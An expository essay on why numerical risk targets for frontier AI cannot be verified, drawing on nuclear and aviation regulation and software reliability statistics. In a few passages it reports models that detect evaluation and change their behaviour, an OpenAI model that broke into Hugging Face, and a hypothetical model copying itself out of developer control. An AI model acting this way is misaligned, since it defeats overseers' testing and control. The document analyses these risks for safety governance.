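# Replacing unverifiable AI risk targets with design rules and required practices

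## Risk targets and the rules that can stand in for them

A risk target is a numerical limit on the probability of a stated harm, for example one in a million per year. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have used such limits since the 1980s, and some AI researchers now want one for the most capable AI systems. A target works only if somebody can verify that a system meets it, which means showing, with evidence an independent assessor can check, that the risk is below the target at a stated level of confidence. This is usually impractical for very rare disasters, largely because the testing or waiting would take far too long.

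Regulators in the older industries have always supplemented numerical risk targets with rules about which accidents a plant must survive, how many layers of protection it needs, how much its owner must spend on making it safer and how its engineers must work. An inspector can directly check compliance with most of these rules, but the case for borrowing them for AI depends on whether following them makes a disaster less likely.

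### Three risk targets

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines risk thresholds as limits on the acceptable level of "estimated risk". Nobody observes a risk of one in a million, so somebody has to calculate it, and the regulator compares the result with the limit.

One of the best-known examples comes from British nuclear regulation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, publishes principles for its inspectors. Under the current consultation draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a risk is unacceptable if a given person has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by radiation from an accident. Inspectors stop pressing for improvements when that chance is below 1 in 1,000,000. The figures guide inspectors but have no legal status. They trace back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell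 B reactor, whose 1986 report recommended that the government's safety body publish tolerable levels of risk, which HSE (1988) did.

These are limits on individual risk, which *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes as the annual probability of death of a single person. Societal risk is the probability of an event that kills many people at once. A plant might expose each of its neighbors to a tiny risk and still be capable of killing thousands of them on the same day, so ONR has a separate pair of figures for accidents with 100 or more deaths. A limit for AI catastrophe would be a limit on societal risk.

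Aviation measures exposure in flight hours instead of years. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *AC 25.1309-1B* gives manufacturers of large airplanes a way to show compliance. Under this approach, each "catastrophic failure condition" should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Such a condition is a failure or combination of failures that would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane.

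That limit applies to each failure condition separately, not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where it came from. Accident records, plus the assumption that aircraft systems were to blame for a tenth of accidents, gave about four systems-caused accidents per 10 million hours. The goal became fewer than one. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each received a hundredth of the allowance:

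10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The figure of 100 conditions is a round guess, and the aircraft's overall accident rate depends on the actual number. An aircraft with a thousand such conditions could meet the limit for each one and still have a systems accident every million hours, ten times the intended rate.

The AI example is only a proposal, made by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who sat on the panel that graded AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In a statement published with the grades, he asked for proof that developers can reduce the annual risk of losing control of their systems to one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". He added that the companies admit the risk could be one in ten or even one in three, and that they can neither justify nor improve those numbers.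 According to Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell wants the developer to show before deployment that the risk is below the threshold.

Russell makes the nuclear comparison himself, but it is loose. One in a hundred million is ten times stricter than the lowest figure in the British draft, 1 in 10 million per year for accidents with 100 or more deaths. In Koch's account, the figure is one in a million per year for a reactor meltdown and one in a hundred million for an asteroid strike. A stricter limit for a worse harm is defensible, but it means that no reactor regulator has already shown how to verify this one.

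### How a calculation produces the number

Where accidents are too rare to count, analysts usually estimate their frequency with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk* describes PRA as an organized way of asking how likely fires, system failures and similar events are, and what they would lead to. The analyst lists the initiating events that could start an accident, works out which protections would then have to fail, multiplies the frequency of each initiating event by the probabilities of those failures, and adds up the results. In an example with invented figures, an operator fills a fuel tank while watching a level gauge. An alarm sounds when the gauge reads high, and a separate switch shuts the inlet valve if the fuel reaches the top. The switch's probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that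 it fails when called upon, is 1 in 100. Once every two years the operator starts a delivery too big for the space left, and one time in ten nobody reacts to the alarm, so this sequence causes 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 overflows per year. Once every ten years the gauge sticks, and the alarm doesn't sound because it uses the same gauge, so this sequence causes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 overflows per year. The total is 0.0015 per year, or one overflow in about 670 years.

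The stuck gauge is a simple example of common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several protections at once. An analyst who overlooked the shared gauge would have multiplied by another tenth, making that sequence look ten times rarer than it is. A sequence the analyst never thought of adds nothing to the total. The hard part of a PRA is knowing that the list of sequences is complete and that the probabilities apply to the equipment actually installed.

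### Rules on outcomes, designs and conduct

Safety rules differ in what an inspector has to look at, and the tank can illustrate this too.

A regulator could require that the tank overflow no more than once in 10,000 years. This rule on the outcome is a risk target. The inspector cannot wait 10,000 years to check it, so has to audit the calculation instead. On the figures above, the tank misses the target by a factor of 15.

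The regulator could instead require that no single failure cause an overflow. This design rule is a deterministic requirement, which means that an inspector can check it without calculating a probability. The inspector uses the drawings to work out what would happen if each component failed on its own. The tank passes because the switch still shuts the valve if the gauge sticks, and the operator still has the gauge and the alarm if the switch fails.

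So the same tank breaks the outcome rule but satisfies the design rule. The reverse is also possible. Suppose an automatic tank has no separate switch and relies on one gauge that, according to its maker, sticks once in 100,000 years. If that figure is right, the tank easily meets the target, but it still breaks the single-failure rule. Which tank to consider safer depends on how much one trusts the figure, and a regulator who doesn't trust it has good reason to prefer the single-failure rule.

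The regulator could also require the owner to test the switch every year, log the result, train the operators and review any change to the equipment. These are rules on conduct, or process requirements, which set out how an organization must work. The inspector checks compliance by reading the log and talking to the staff, but nothing in the log proves that the tank will not overflow.

Conduct does affect the number, however. Suppose the switch breaks about once in 50 years and nobody notices until the next test. With yearly tests, it is broken for half a year in every 50 on average, which gives a pfd of 1 in 100. If the owner stops testing for ten years, the average over that decade rises to nearly 1 in 10. The calculated overflow frequency rises almost as steeply, though the hardware and the drawings have not changed.

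Real regimes mix all of these. The FAA's one-in-a-billion target is an outcome rule. The FAA also tells designers to assume that any single element can fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and that such a failure must not be catastrophic. For complex electronics and software, it relies on development assurance, which is confidence based on how rigorously engineers specified, built and checked the system. The single-fault rule already applied to early aircraft. The FAA added probabilities in 1982, when systems had become complicated enough that engineers needed help judging whether the backups were adequate, and its guidance still treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgment. Worries that the existing techniques might not cover highly integrated, software-based systems followed in 1998.

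Under the same guidance, escape slides and emergency lighting are exempt from the probability requirement, because an evacuation can unfold in too many ways for anyone to determine the probability. The FAA instead requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations for that equipment, and considers this approach acceptable for safety.

### Four substitutes

Four families of rule do most of this work in the older industries.

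A design basis is the fixed set of accidents and conditions that a system must be shown to withstand. The NRC's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines one such accident as a postulated event that a nuclear facility must survive without losing what it needs to protect public health and safety. Defense in depth means using successive layers of protection so that the failure of one does not by itself cause the harm. Reactor fuel, for example, is surrounded by metal tubes, a steel vessel and a concrete containment building. ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is the British duty to reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Required practices are process requirements used as the main evidence of safety, typically where nobody can measure the failure rate well enough, as with software.

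Design-basis rules and defense in depth mostly concern the design, and required practices concern conduct. ALARP fits neither description. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* puts the stopping point where further risk reduction involves "grossly disproportionate" expense for the safety gained. Suppose the tank's owner could fit a second, independent switch. An inspector can't decide from the drawings alone whether the owner has to buy it, because that depends on the price, how much the switch would cut the risk, and what an overflow would do to the neighborhood. So ALARP is not purely deterministic. It is not purely a process rule either, since an owner with perfect records who leaves out a cheap and effective switch has still failed in the duty. Applying ALARP therefore requires some estimate of risk, rough or precise, to compare with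 cost.

A safety case combines all this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the tank, it might contain the overflow calculation, the single-failure analysis, the test log and the reasons for not buying a second switch. British nuclear operators must produce a safety case as a condition of their license. ONR cautions that producing one does not by itself make an installation safe, because somebody still has to carry out what the case assumes.

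### Frontier AI and the missing accident record

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. The term usually means the most capable of these models at a given time. The Future of Life Institute's index graded eight leading developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta in the United States and Britain, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in China.

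Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told the US Senate that AI engineers used to build systems from components they understood, as aeronautical and nuclear engineers do. Developers now produce models by training, in which a computer makes an enormous number of small adjustments to billions or trillions of parameters until the model performs well on vast quantities of data. Anyone with access can look at the parameters, but they are largely impossible to understand. An analyst repeating the tank calculation would have no parts list for the model itself and no table of how often each part fails.

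There is also no long history of accidents from which to estimate the risk. The aviation target started from a count of real accidents per 10 million hours. Catastrophic harm from a frontier model, such as mass deaths from an AI-assisted weapon or a permanent loss of human control, has no comparable count. Gardels reports one serious incident in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A handful of such incidents shows that something can go wrong but provides little basis for estimating how often the worst outcome would follow.

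The models also change too fast for a record to build up. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its December 2025 index on November 8, and by publication Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model that the grades did not cover. Years of safe flights by one type of airliner are good evidence about the next year's flights by the same type, but a good year with one AI model is much weaker evidence about a successor with new capabilities.

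*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds the same gap in narrower uses of AI, such as emergency response and urgent medical triage, where society has no agreed failure rate and no accident record to derive one from. It proposes that regulators start a public process to set the rates.

Developers mostly rely instead on what Ziosi and colleagues describe as capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that, once reached, oblige the developer to add safeguards or stop. Ability is a proxy for risk that shows what harm a model could contribute to but leaves out much of what determines how likely the harm is, such as who has access and what they want. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the companies' published policies and found that no developer had stated its tolerance for risk as a combination of severity and probability. xAI came closest to a number, with a misuse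 threshold of more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage, but it set no probability for harm of that size.

Some researchers are trying to adapt the calculation to AI anyway. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sorts likelihoods into bands, each ten times wider than the next, so that an assessor can place a scenario between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 without claiming more precision. The assessor still needs evidence for that rough judgment, and for loss of control the evidence is still thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only weak plausibility for most of the steps that such an event would require, and warned policymakers to read the result as a baseline for monitoring, "not a risk ceiling". A risk target needs strong evidence that a disaster is rare, which weak evidence that one can happen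 does not provide.

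## When a risk target cannot be verified

A regulator who asks whether a system meets its risk target can end up in one of three positions. For example, a reactor shutdown system might be required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no higher than 1 in 10,000. If it fails 12 times in 10,000 trial demands, it has almost certainly missed the target, and the engineers have to fix it. In the second case, the true pfd is 1 in 100,000, but the testers only have time for 5,000 demands. The system handles all of them without failing, but a system with twice the permitted pfd would also do so more than a third of the time, so the developer has met the target and cannot show it. In the third case, nobody can run a realistic test. One analyst estimates the pfd at 1 in 1,000, another at 1 in 100,000, and the regulator cannot tell whether the system meets the target.

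The label "unverifiable" can cover two different problems. A good system may lack proof that it meets the target, in which case more evidence is needed. If the risk estimate straddles the target, however, that usually means nobody understands well enough how the system fails. A regulator also can't use a clean record to distinguish a good system from a slightly bad one that has been lucky so far, because both have the same record.

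### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of

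(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. To show a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need 30,000 demands without a failure, or about 47,000 if one demand fails. The developer should also build a system well inside the target, because a system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 demands without a failure, compared with 74% for a system ten times better.

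The same formula works for failures per hour, with hours in place of trials. Showing that a system meets the FAA's figure of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would still need about 340 years.

The approximation is rough for short records, so solving the original equation is better. For ten accident-free years, it gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26, so the record excludes only a yearly risk above about 26%. An industry relying on its record alone would need about 300 accident-free years to show a yearly risk below 1%, and about 300 million years to show one below the one in a hundred million that Russell wants for loss of control.

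A confidence level of 95% means that a system that misses the target would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. People easily misread it as a 95% chance that this system meets the target. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, stresses that the two have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on both. To calculate the chance that the system meets the target, an assessor has to take the Bayesian approach, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in.

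Starting beliefs can shorten the testing, but somebody has to justify them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out what happens when an assessor starts with no particular view. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s).

After a thousand hours of testing without a failure, a system has even odds of running another thousand without one, and about one chance in a thousand of running another million. An assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must already have nearly all of that confidence before the test begins. Assessors can rarely defend a complete set of starting beliefs, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* recommends a conservative method that needs only a partial one, such as 80% confidence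 that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The conclusion still depends on how well the assessor can justify that 80%.

### Why finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the wait

The classic statement of the problem comes from two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. That means one failure per ten billion hours on average. They calculated how long testers would expect to wait for the first failure:

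| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even this overstates what the test can show, because one failure is very little evidence. If the testers stop at the first failure, and set the test to wrongly reject a good system 5% of the time, the test will accept a system ten times worse than required more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts that error to about 1%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

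Software engineers had hoped that reliability growth models would spare them from testing the final program for a million years. They record how often the program fails as they remove one bug after another, fit a curve to the improvement, and use the curve to estimate the failure rate of the corrected version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier NASA experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted line, each fix cuts the failure rate about fourfold.

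At ten inputs per second, the requirement is about 3 failures per 10¹⁵ inputs. The fitted line reaches that rate after engineers have removed 23 bugs. But they can't remove a bug until it causes a failure, and the last few bugs rarely cause one. The model predicts that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the six programs in the experiment, the predicted wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The calculation also assumes that a line fitted to six points holds for another eleven orders of magnitude, and checking that assumption would require the same impossible amount of testing.

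Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from the diminishing returns in real debugging. Early fixes bring large improvements because they remove the bugs that cause frequent failures. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing each one helps less. Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs, since nobody can show by experiment that the programs fail independently.

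Testing can still verify some targets, but it is impractical when software that handles many inputs per second must meet a very strict requirement. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system receives one input a day and testers can run ten a second, the testing time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Running the 30,000 demands for a shutdown system is also feasible if each simulated emergency takes a few minutes. Testing becomes infeasible at the levels usually set as targets for catastrophes.

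### What more testing would not fix

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft manufacturers because models are easy to copy. A developer can put millions of questions to a model and count the dangerous answers. Some methods can also forecast behavior a little beyond the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test question would draw out a given bad behavior, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They found that the highest probability in a set of questions rises predictably as the set grows. Extending that trend let them forecast behavior across up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. Testing a million questions might therefore help a developer predict how a model will behave across a billion real ones.

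But the 3/n formula assumes independent trials that resemble real use, and 30,000 rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 30,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) works out how confident a cautious assessor should be in a system if the tests might depend on one another. As tests pass without a failure, confidence first rises much as it would with independent tests, then grows more slowly, peaks, and falls toward zero. It falls because a very long run of successes could also mean that the tests keep exercising the same easy part of the system.

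A risk target is also harder to verify when people are trying to cause the failure. The emergencies a shutdown system handles are not usually designed to defeat it, but someone trying to get weapon instructions out of a model can search for the one phrasing in a million that works and use it again the next day. A low failure rate on typical questions is therefore weak evidence that the model will withstand a determined attacker. Attackers also change their methods, so an estimate built around an old method soon needs replacing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ransomware group known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data, which increasingly just steals it.

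According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behavior accordingly. When that happens, tests sample the model's behavior under evaluation rather than in deployment, so running more of them doesn't help.

Testing also cannot cover an accident that nobody thought to test for. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some problems, such as an AI agent's reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. *Dark Speculation* (2025) similarly notes that users may find new applications for a model or new ways of prompting it after its release. The tank calculation had the same weakness. The problem is worse for frontier AI because the same model writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs, and nobody has a complete list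 of what it does.

Finally, the system and its uses change after the test, though some of the evidence may carry over. In a worked example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor starts out 80% confident in an autonomous vehicle's safety, and the vehicle then moves to a somewhat easier setting. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it to only about 89.9%, and further old evidence barely increases it, because the assessor's starting assumptions limit how high it can go. The example also depends on having some reason to think the new setting is no harsher, in this case fewer adverse scenarios. A new AI model with new abilities and new users often gives reason to think the new setting is harsher.

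### How people estimate AI risk now

Without a usable record or a sufficient test, what remains is judgment, which researchers collect and combine in several ways.

The simplest way to estimate the risk is to ask people. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports how 1,321 AI researchers answered a survey question about the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. Kauk then put the same question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered around 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk points out that the models are probably repeating what people have written, including earlier surveys, so their answers should not be treated as a better measurement.

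A more structured approach is to break a harm into steps and estimate each one. Murray and colleagues did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. In each scenario, the yearly damage depends on how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much harm a success causes. They connected these factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that feed into it. One input is the hardest task an AI model can complete on a standard hacking test, so the network can estimate the risk from models that do not exist yet.

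Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They worked separately, discussed their estimates at a workshop and then estimated again. A computer repeatedly drew values from each expert's ranges and combined them to produce a spread of possible totals. For the other eight scenarios, a language model produced the estimates in place of the experts.

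In the ransomware scenario, where the two sets of estimators could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Once these estimates were multiplied together, the human estimate of how much AI increases the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The human estimates also spread out as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is a problem for risk targets, which matter most for models nobody has seen yet. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

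Ordinary cybercrime is also a favorable case because it happens all the time. Berkeley researchers had less data for *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a Bayesian network for deciding when a model has crossed a limit. Where observations are scarce, the network treats an expert's opinion as a small set of imaginary observations, and the set is larger if the expert is more confident. Real data can later outweigh the opinion. This is a sensible way to combine evidence, but until real data arrive, the precision of the output depends on how confident the experts were.

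Some researchers do not estimate the probability of catastrophes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores the pathways by which AI could cause a civilization-scale disaster, but warns that the scores cannot be converted into a probability without a separate model and supporting evidence.

Many leading practitioners accept that these methods are immature. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that many current models may give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. A lower bound can show that a system has missed its target, but not that it has met it. Most models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Experts would struggle to estimate all the possible correlations,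 since even ten inputs form 45 pairs. Above all, nobody can check the results against past events, as insurers can with flood models, because the AI catastrophes in question have not happened.

If the survey's median of 5% is right and the risk is spread evenly over a century, the annual risk is 0.05%, or 50,000 times Russell's limit. AI would meet the target if the researchers who answered 0% were right. The estimates range too widely to settle the matter, but they give a regulator no reason to presume that the target is probably met and merely hard to prove.

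### A ceiling that halves every year

Imagine a law that caps the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% in its first year and halves the cap every year after that. There is a good reason to design it this way. A constant cap of 1% a year would allow a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century, while the halving cap adds up to

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + 0.125% + … = 2%.

(The exact figure is 1.99%, because a catastrophe can happen for the first time only once.) Suppose the best available estimates cannot distinguish between yearly risks below 0.1%. This assumption is generous to the estimates, judging by the surveys and models above.

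| Year | Cap for the year | Total allowed so far | Accident-free years needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | about 300 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.5% | about 600 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 1.75% | about 1,200 |
| 4 | 0.125% | 1.875% | about 2,400 |
| 5 | 0.0625% | 1.9375% | about 4,800 |

In year five the cap drops below what anybody can measure. From then on, the regulator cannot tell a developer who keeps to it from one who exceeds it. If the true risk then stayed at 0.1% a year, just under the limit of detection, the total risk after 50 years would be about 6.5%, and no annual check would have caught the breach.

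A one-time improvement in the estimates would only delay the problem. If assessors could resolve 0.01%, a tenfold improvement, they could verify the cap through year seven but not in year eight. To keep up permanently, they would have to double the precision of their estimates every year. A clean record cannot supply that precision because, as the last column shows, the evidence required doubles each year, while the record grows by only one year.

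The halving cap is still a coherent statement of how much risk society is willing to take. The example shows only that the law needs to specify in advance what happens in year five.

### What a regulator can do instead

One response is to refuse permission until the developer shows that the system meets the target. Russell's demand for proof before deployment is an example. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who creates the risk, and it never lets a dangerous system through just because nobody could measure the danger. It also blocks systems that are in fact safe enough, and if no known method could provide the proof, refusal amounts to a ban of unknown length. Whether refusal is justified depends on how useful the system would have been and how bad the accident would be. A ban also works only on developers the regulator can enforce it against.

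The regulator could instead let the system operate on a small scale and expand as evidence builds up. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this, "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stage of deployment depends on a cautious prediction from the safe operation so far. Suppose a system has completed 3,000 trips without an accident, which puts the 95% upper limit on its accident rate at 1 in 1,000 trips. At that limit, the chance of an accident in the next 100 trips is about 10%. If the regulator permits those trips and they are also accident-free, that justifies a slightly larger batch next time.

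Starting with a small deployment suits self-driving cars, because a single crash is terrible but limited, and the company can stop the fleet afterward. It suits AI models to the extent that a small deployment can do only a little harm. A trial with a hundred users limits the damage from bad medical advice, but it may do little about a model that helps one of those users make a pathogen, or one that copies itself out of the developer's control. In those cases, a regulator would have to limit what the model can do or connect to, rather than the size of the deployment.

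A third possibility is to accept a weaker target that testing can verify. Raising the permitted probability of failure on demand from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 cuts the number of demands the system must handle without a failure from 30,000 to 3,000. Nuclear regulators similarly cap the reliability that a plant may claim for its software. A weaker target lets everybody see how much risk the regulator is accepting. But it does not reduce the risk, and the people exposed lose the assurance of the stricter limit. For a catastrophe on the scale Russell has in mind, any target weak enough to verify from experience would be far too lax, since ten years without a catastrophe would show with 95% confidence only that the annual risk is below about 26%.

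The remaining option is substitution, in which the regulator stops asking for proof of the number and instead requires things an inspector can check, such as a backup for every critical component, a margin against listed accidents or a record of independent reviews. Butler and Finelli presented their own conclusion as a choice between relaxing the reliability requirement and giving up on measuring it by experiment, and wrote that "Neither option is very appealing." Substitution is a form of the second option, with other evidence meant to make up for the missing measurement.

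A regulator can combine these, for example by permitting a limited release under checkable rules while refusing anything larger. But none of them follows from the failure to verify, which shows only that nobody knows whether the system meets its target. To conclude that checkable rules should be used instead, a regulator must also accept that the rules lower the risk and that the remaining risk is worth taking compared with waiting or restricting the system. Somebody who doubts either premise can accept everything Butler and Finelli wrote about testing and still refuse permission.

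When the FAA exempted escape slides, it also had to decide that its substitute requirements were good enough, because the probability of a successful evacuation would have been just as hard to determine if the slides had been useless.

The judgment about how much risk is acceptable tends to stay hidden. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post from the nonprofit SaferAI, argues that a company choosing a capability threshold is implicitly choosing a risk tolerance, whether it realizes it or not. The post describes a typical disagreement over whether a company's safeguards are sufficient. One person worries about a scenario with more than a million deaths, the other puts its probability at 5%, and they find that they actually disagree about whether 5% is acceptable. A rule about safeguards, backups or reviews would not settle that question.

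The case for replacing a risk target also depends on why the target failed. If the evidence suggests that a system is well over the limit, replacing the limit with a list of required practices could make a probable breach formally compliant without making anyone safer. The case is much stronger when engineers have good independent reasons to think the system is safe, and only the impossible amount of testing needed to confirm it is missing. Aircraft software has often been in that position, but risk estimates for frontier AI vary too widely to say the same of it.

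## Design-basis rules: withstanding a fixed list of accidents

Under a design-basis rule, a designer has to show that the plant would survive each accident on a fixed list, but not how often those accidents happen. The rule is therefore an obvious substitute for a risk target that nobody can verify, though how well it protects depends on which accidents the list includes.

### The method, applied to a broken pipe

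The standard example is a loss-of-coolant accident. Water under high pressure carries heat away from a reactor's fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with about 6 or 7% of full power. That is enough to melt the core unless emergency pumps replace the water.

The designer starts by choosing accidents severe enough to represent all others of their kind. The US rule, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR), covers pipe breaks of every size, up to a complete break of the largest pipe with water pouring out of both ends. The designer must analyze enough break sizes and locations to be confident of having found the worst case, which is not necessarily the largest break.

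The designer then assumes that other things go wrong too. Under the draft principles of ONR, the British nuclear regulator, the analysis should include the worst single failure anywhere in the safety equipment. It should also assume that the worst permitted combination of equipment is out of service for maintenance and that the plant is in the least favorable operating state the rules permit. The analyst assumes that ordinary equipment will not help, and that it will malfunction if that would make the accident worse. Operators' actions count only if the operators would have enough time, information and training.

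These assumptions determine how much equipment the plant needs. If one emergency pump is enough to cool the core, the plant needs four, because designers assume that the first pump's water escapes through the broken pipe, the second pump fails to start, and the third is out for maintenance. They can work this out without knowing how often pumps fail. This reasoning is why the EPR, the reactor that EDF is building at Hinkley Point in England, has four emergency cooling systems.

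Designers then calculate how hot the fuel gets, using conservative inputs. Under the traditional US method, they assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power and that decay heat is 20% above the standard values. Since 1988, they have been able to use a realistic model instead, but they must estimate its uncertainty and show a "high level of probability" that the results stay within the limits.

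Under those fixed limits, the metal tubes around the fuel must not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C), because hotter tubes react quickly with steam, turn brittle and may shatter when cold water reaches them. Oxidation may consume no more than 17% of a tube's thickness, and the reaction may release no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the tubing reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, for as long as the fuel needs cooling. If the calculated peak temperature is 1,900 °F, the plant has a margin of 300 °F. An owner who later finds an error that changes the calculated peak by more than 50 °F must report it within 30 days.

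A design can have a safety margin for the accidents it assumes and still fail disastrously in a slightly worse one. ONR therefore also expects evidence that there is no "cliff edge", where a small change in the assumptions would cause a disproportionate increase in harm.

### Rules that came before the numbers

In the United States, design-basis rules came before risk targets. The case for using them for AI is that they give regulators a fallback when a risk target has failed.

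In 1970 and 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small-scale tests of emergency cooling for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), some tests suggested that steam pressure could slow the cooling and that much of the emergency water could escape through the break. The commission tried and failed to keep the results from the public and Congress. During the controversy, Senator John Pastore asked for a probabilistic evaluation of reactor safety. The commission issued the loss-of-coolant rule in January 1974, while the evaluation was still under way. The Reactor Safety Study, the first probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of reactor safety, followed in 1975.

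So American regulators had no numerical target to give up. They only had to judge roughly how likely each accident was, but they calculated its consequences in detail. PRA later gave them a way to look for accidents missing from the list, although its results were hard to verify. An official review in 1978 found that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its uncertainty, partly because it could not quantify common-cause failures. In 1984, an NRC report put severe core damage at about once in 10,000 reactor-years and noted that there was too little data to check the figure directly.

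Nuclear regulators already had a working list when they added calculations to look for its gaps, but an AI regulator who adopts a list because the calculations are too weak would have to find the gaps some other way.

### Single failures and hidden failures in aircraft

Aviation regulators apply a similar rule to failures. The regulation that the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised requires catastrophic failure conditions in large airplanes to be extremely improbable, the term behind the one-in-a-billion figure. It also requires that no single failure cause such a condition, however reliable the part is.

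The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes only two exceptions, in which the agency treats a catastrophe caused by a single failure as extremely improbable. Either the failure would be catastrophic only under extremely rare operating or environmental conditions, or it is so physically implausible that the FAA agrees nobody should expect it to happen.

An airplane manufacturer's engineers work out what would happen if each function of the airplane and its systems failed, rather than receiving a list of accidents from the regulator. They start from the failure, whereas a nuclear designer adds a failure to an accident that is already happening. In both industries the usual remedy is a backup. Nie, Stretch and colleagues (2006), in *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to the Advanced CANDU Reactor (ACR)*, explain that the nuclear criterion is meant to address random failures.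 A second pump helps if the first one wears out, but not if both contain the same design mistake.

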